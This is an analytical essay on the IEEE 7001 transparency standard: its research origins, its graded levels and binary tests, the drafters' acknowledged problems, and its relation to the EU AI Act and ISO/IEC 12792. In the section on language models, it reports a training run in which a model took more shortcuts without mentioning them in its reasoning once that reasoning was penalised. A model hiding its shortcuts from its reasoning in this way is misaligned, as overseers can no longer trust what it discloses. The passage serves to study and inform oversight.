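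Some of the 2021 paper's text also resembles the 2017 article without citing it. In the 2017 article, Theodorou and colleagues wrote that the EPSRC's principle keeps users aware of the "manufactured, mechanical, and thus artificial nature of the robot". The 2021 paper uses similar wording, "well aware of the manufactured and thus artificial nature of the robot". Theodorou is the only person who co-wrote all four of the cited works, and three of them appear within a few paragraphs in the section on P7001's definition, so he probably drafted or edited part of that section. It could also have been Wortham, who co-wrote both the 2017 article and the 2021 paper. This is evidence about who wrote the paper explaining the standard, but much weaker evidence about who wrote the standard's own definition.

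Other researchers have at least as good a claim to the levels themselves. The paper's two tables of levels contain only one citation, beside level 3 for users, to 2020 work by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues on a "Why did you do that?" button for robots. Louise Dennis was also an author of the P7001 paper. For accident investigators, the paper cites Winfield and Jirotka's *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) for the general need for a flight recorder and as an outline of what the data logger at level 2 requires. These citations don't establish where the ideas came from. Winfield's post of February 2017 included a robot that could explain an odd action to its owner, three years before Koeman and Dennis published their work on the button.

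The same caution applies to the resemblance between P7001's stakeholder groups and the argument for different levels of detail. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson published that argument in April 2016, ten months before Winfield named his five groups. But they mainly contrasted end users with developers, and developers are not one of P7001's groups. Bryson and Winfield had both helped to write the EPSRC principles in 2011, so similar ideas could have developed independently in the two projects from that common background.

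### Where the standard departs from the research

A user manual is enough for level 1 for users, although Theodorou and colleagues had argued that documentation alone does not inform some users adequately. They wanted documentation as well as a live mechanism, and level 1 is only the starting point, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. However, a care robot could earn level 1 for users even if the person it cares for cannot follow a manual.

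None of the user levels in the paper's table requires a live display of the robot's decisions, the only form of transparency that the Bath experiments tested for accuracy. Level 2 only makes the manual interactive. ABOD3 most closely resembles level 5 for accident investigators, where designers supply tools for visualising the robot's log, but the paper does not connect the two. In the published standard, the continuous explanation at level 5 for users is closer to the "always-on" mechanism of 2016 and to the idea of adjusting the detail to the user, but there is no documented link.

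The hospital cleaning robot in the worked example uses lights and sounds to indicate what it is doing. The R5 results are a reason to check whether people would understand these signals. R5 also had flashing lights, and people who saw them without the display still scored badly, although its designers meant the lights to attract people, not to explain the robot.

At levels 3 and 4, P7001 relies on questions and answers. Wortham and colleagues had warned that dialogue does not suit every situation, because it takes computing power and the user's time and attention. A year earlier, they had thought that explanations in ordinary language might serve non-specialists better than a diagram of the plan, but none of their experiments compared the two.

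## How well do the standard's tests work, and who uses them?

P7001's tests establish whether a system has a feature, but not whether anyone understands the information it provides. An assessor can give a care robot level 3 for users because it has a working "why did you just do that?" function, without watching an owner use it. The definition of transparency requires information in a form meaningful to the stakeholder, but the abridged levels in *IEEE P7001* include no trial with users, so the assessor has to judge from the product alone whether its owner would understand the answer.

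The drafters reasoned that a user's understanding depends heavily on how the documentation is presented and how easily the user can get at it. If a system has a transparency feature, it is fairly safe to infer that accident investigators will understand the system better, since they know how to read a log and may have nothing to investigate without one. The same inference is much less safe for users. ABOD3's display of R5's plan would have passed a test that checked only whether the feature was present, yet many people who saw the display still misunderstood the robot.

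To measure understanding, a manufacturer would have to recruit people like its customers, question them and set a pass mark, and the result would vary with the sample. Checking for a feature takes less work and is easier to repeat. The working group could still have reserved a user trial for one of the higher levels, for example by asking owners what the robot would do in a situation they had not yet seen.

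### Difficulties the drafters acknowledged

The drafters believed P7001 was the first attempt at a standard on transparency, and their paper describes what they found hard. They debated whether a log was enough or whether stakeholders needed an explanation. A log leaves interpretation to the reader, while an explanation is the system's own interpretation, which can add errors or biases. If a car reports that it braked for a pedestrian, an investigator might accept this without checking the camera images, which would show that the pedestrian was a shadow. The levels for investigators reduce this risk because level 4 adds the reasons for decisions to the recorded inputs and outputs without replacing them. Users don't have this safeguard, since a robot can qualify for level 3 with a "why" function even if it gives them no record to check the answers against.

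The group also found it hard to foresee what people would want transparency for, which made it difficult to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. Someone who asks what a delivery robot is recording may want to avoid being recorded or to make a complaint, and each purpose requires different information. A standard for delivery robots alone could list such purposes, but P7001 had to cover every autonomous system.

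Another difficulty was the medium of explanation. The drafters noticed a tendency to assume that explanations should be written or spoken, although a diagram may be clearer and an alarm is better if everyone nearby has to know at once. Yet their abridged version of level 3 for users accepts only displayed or spoken text, so a diagram like ABOD3's, the kind of display the Bath experiments tested, might not qualify.

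Over-confidence is probably the most serious problem on the list. The drafters cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. They worry that explanations may add to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems more than they deserve. Transparency in P7001 is meant to calibrate users' confidence, which sometimes means lowering it. A test that only checks whether an explanation is present can't distinguish one that does this from one that only reassures. A robot could therefore move from level 1 to level 3 and make its owner worse at judging when to rely on it.

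### Privacy, security and systems that learn

Transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. RoboTED might reveal personal information about its owner if, for instance, a visiting child asks why it mentioned the dentist. Keeping a system's workings secret is also often a first defence against attackers. The separate scales help a little, since a manufacturer can show certifiers its source code without publishing it.

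For the rest, the drafters rely on an ethical risk assessment and on established security standards such as ISO 27001. They cite the standard's example of a medical decision support system, where someone verifies that patient data is encrypted and that only a defined list of providers can see it. The hospital can disclose how it protects the records without disclosing any of them. This doesn't help with RoboTED, because its explanation contains the private information.

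The drafters left open whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand its resulting behaviour. They thought such networks were a problem for explainability at least, though not necessarily for transparency in general. The higher levels for certifiers are also difficult to meet for systems that learn, because researchers are still working out how to verify such systems.

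The drafters argue that these systems are still worth assessing, because an assessment is especially valuable if it exposes gaps and people need an honest appraisal of how transparent a system is. This is persuasive where a buyer can demand an assessment. A hospital choosing between two diagnosis systems, for example, would want to know that neither can explain its advice. But the standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer that expects poor ratings can choose not to request an assessment.

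### A low minimum for compliance

The drafters accept that level 1 for a single group, the minimum for compliance, may be adequate for some harmless systems with a narrow use. They commit to little about riskier systems, and are reasonably sure only that a system that doesn't reach level 1 for any group is not transparent enough. Because the minimum is low, they want the full set of ratings reported, never just a claim of compliance. However, a manufacturer could still truthfully print "complies with IEEE 7001" on the box of a barely transparent product.

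The standard gives each stakeholder group its own scale, and no level above 1 is mandatory, even for a driverless car. In *Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency*, Lund and Bevara (2025) praise the standard as a critical advancement but misdescribe it as a single scale that runs from manuals for consumer products to full access for high-risk systems. They also write that the higher levels are mandatory for critical systems such as autonomous vehicles. If academics who review transparency standards overestimate what compliance means, customers probably will too.

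Requiring level 1 for all five groups would have made a bare claim of compliance more informative. RoboTED would have met this requirement once it had a data recorder. The drafters had a reason not to include it, since they thought the groups' needs were independent and varied greatly between systems, but it would have ruled out the worst cases.

### What language models change

Language models can now give fluent answers to "why" and "what if" questions, which robots could not do in 2021. A plausible but wrong answer would satisfy an assessor who checks only that the system has this function, but it would not meet P7001's requirement for honesty.

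Unreliable explanations were a problem before chatbots. Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed a draft ISO specification of explanation methods alongside P7001. They warned that some of the methods might not reflect how a system had reached its decision, and that the same method could give different explanations of the same decision on different runs.

More recent evidence concerns what language models write while they work on a task. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this didn't mean the model took fewer shortcuts. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have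 thought it had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The result applies only indirectly to P7001's "why" function, because a model's working notes differ from its answer to an owner's question. But it shows that training can change what a model discloses without improving what it does. A toy company that trained its robot to give explanations parents liked would run a similar risk.

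An assessor could check some explanations by experiment. If a care robot's explanation is that it came because its owner called, the assessor can repeat the situation without the call and see whether the robot still comes. Unlike a language model, a planner like R5's also has a record of which named condition triggered which drive, so the designer can take the explanation directly from the program.

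"What if" answers are easier to check in one respect, because the assessor can stage the situation. If the robot says it would phone for help when its owner falls, someone can simulate a fall and see whether it does. Level 4 for users may therefore be easier to verify than level 3, although the drafters ranked it as more demanding. The abridged levels include neither check, and both would take far more work than confirming that the robot answers questions.

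### Who uses the standard?

The drafters named two signs that P7001 had succeeded. People would apply it to real robots and AI systems, and others would write versions for particular fields, such as vehicles or healthcare, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on. There is little public evidence of either. Published assessments of real products are hard to find, and the best-documented examples are still the fictional RoboTED and nextVac. Companies may be using the standard without saying so, since they would have little reason to publish a transparency specification for a new product. It is unclear whether anyone has begun a version for a particular field.

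The OECD lists *IEEE 7001-2021* in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which shows that it considers the standard relevant but not that anyone has applied it. Lund and Bevara name no organisation that uses it. The IEEE offers the standard, by Winfield and colleagues, free of charge, so cost probably doesn't stop people from reading it.

An independent certificate might give companies a stronger reason to seek an assessment. The IEEE has certification criteria for transparency, but it wrote them for a separate programme on the ethics of autonomous systems. They date from December 2019, two years before it approved 7001. Soler Garrido and colleagues treated the criteria and the standard as different kinds of document and reviewed them separately. A certificate from that programme would not by itself show how a system rates on 7001's levels.

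### The standard and the AI Act

Legislation could also create demand for the standard. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and technical standards supply the detail. Soler Garrido and colleagues examined how much of that detail IEEE documents could provide. Two experts reviewed each document independently and then agreed on scores from 0 to 1, where 1 meant it covered a requirement fully and in enough detail. P7001 scored 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency.

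P7001 scored lowest on transparency, its own subject, because the Act's transparency article requires specific items in a system's instructions for use, whereas the standard is mostly about explaining behaviour. On human oversight, the draft would help people understand a system but had much less on how they could intervene. The reviewers' scores are rough judgements that compare the draft with the Act as the Commission had proposed it, so they don't measure how well the published standard fits the final law.

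P7001's requirements for explanations went further than the proposed Act's. The Commission wanted its standards to use mature, robust methods, but the reviewers doubted that many techniques for explaining AI were ready. The working group's decision to challenge designers therefore made the standard's upper levels a poor basis for legal requirements.

A good rating on 7001 also creates no legal presumption that a company meets the Act's requirements. Once the EU has published a reference to a "harmonised" standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company which follows that standard meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards come from three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The IEEE is not one of them.

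The European bodies could still borrow from IEEE 7001, and Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended that they consider doing so, above all for record keeping. It is difficult to tell whether they have, because drafts are confidential during the work. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, described the drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight without mentioning IEEE 7001. According to the newsletter, a new ISO standard on logging would probably cover at least part of the Act's record-keeping requirement. This is only weak evidence that the drafters had not used the IEEE's work, because a short description could easily leave out a draft's sources.

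The European standard on these subjects now has three parts, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists all three as under development. The part on transparency, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, contains requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector. Public consultation on the part on human oversight ends on 7 October 2026, according to the German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

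### A list of information instead of levels

A newer international standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 12792, takes a different approach to transparency. It sorts the information people might need about an AI system into four parts: its context, the system as a whole, the models inside it and the data sets. CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2025) is the European edition, with the same text. Both came out in November 2025.

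ISO/IEC 12792 defines transparency as making appropriate information about a system available to the relevant stakeholders. Unlike P7001's definition, this one doesn't mention honesty or the causes of a system's behaviour. ISO/IEC 12792 also gives organisations more discretion than P7001 does. They may leave out items that don't apply or would reveal proprietary code, and they can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure. The standard provides a common vocabulary for describing systems but no graded scale like P7001's.

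It does suit products built on someone else's AI model. A toy company could refer to the supplier's documentation for the chatbot inside its bear and write its own account of what the bear is for and how people should not use it. The two standards could work together, with 12792 listing what a manufacturer might disclose about the training data and 7001 specifying what a certifier must be able to see. But 12792 has the stronger position in Europe, because member countries' standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards by May 2026.

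### Standards with "teeth"

In his 2020 slides, Theodorou argued that legislation should give standards "teeth" to enforce their adoption. He thought this would take only some tuning of existing regulation, which should aim to assign legal accountability correctly, and cited a 2019 chapter he wrote with Bryson, *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Act went further by adding new requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, after the slides were made, so they don't include his view of it.

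The organisations he and his colleagues had interviewed were less keen on enforcement. They preferred soft regulation because they feared for their competitiveness, and some worried that transparency requirements would force them to disclose what was innovative about their products. They still thought fines or certification could be a good incentive, though certification might attract lobbying. If the EU chose hard regulation, they thought it would need an agency to carry it out.

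The limited evidence of 7001's use fits Theodorou's view that a standard needs legal backing, but legal backing may not be enough. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, argues that enforcing EU technology law depends more on what oversight bodies can see than on what individuals can. She adds that much will depend on the authorities' independence, commitment and resources. If she is right, the most useful parts of 7001 for enforcement are the levels for experts, including the logging requirements that the Commission's reviewers rated highly, but regulators would need staff to read the logs.

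Theodorou also says in his slides that ethics is "not a binary compliance checking". Each of 7001's tests is binary, but to choose the levels, a manufacturer has to weigh the risks and, as in the nextVac example, justify the levels it rejects. Theodorou describes design similarly, as a series of trade-offs such as performance against explainability.

His two demands are hard to reconcile in practice. To make 7001 enforceable, a legislator would have to specify which levels a care robot or a diagnosis system must reach. The manufacturer would then have a fixed list of requirements and could stop once it met them, even if its own risk assessment gave it reason to do more.
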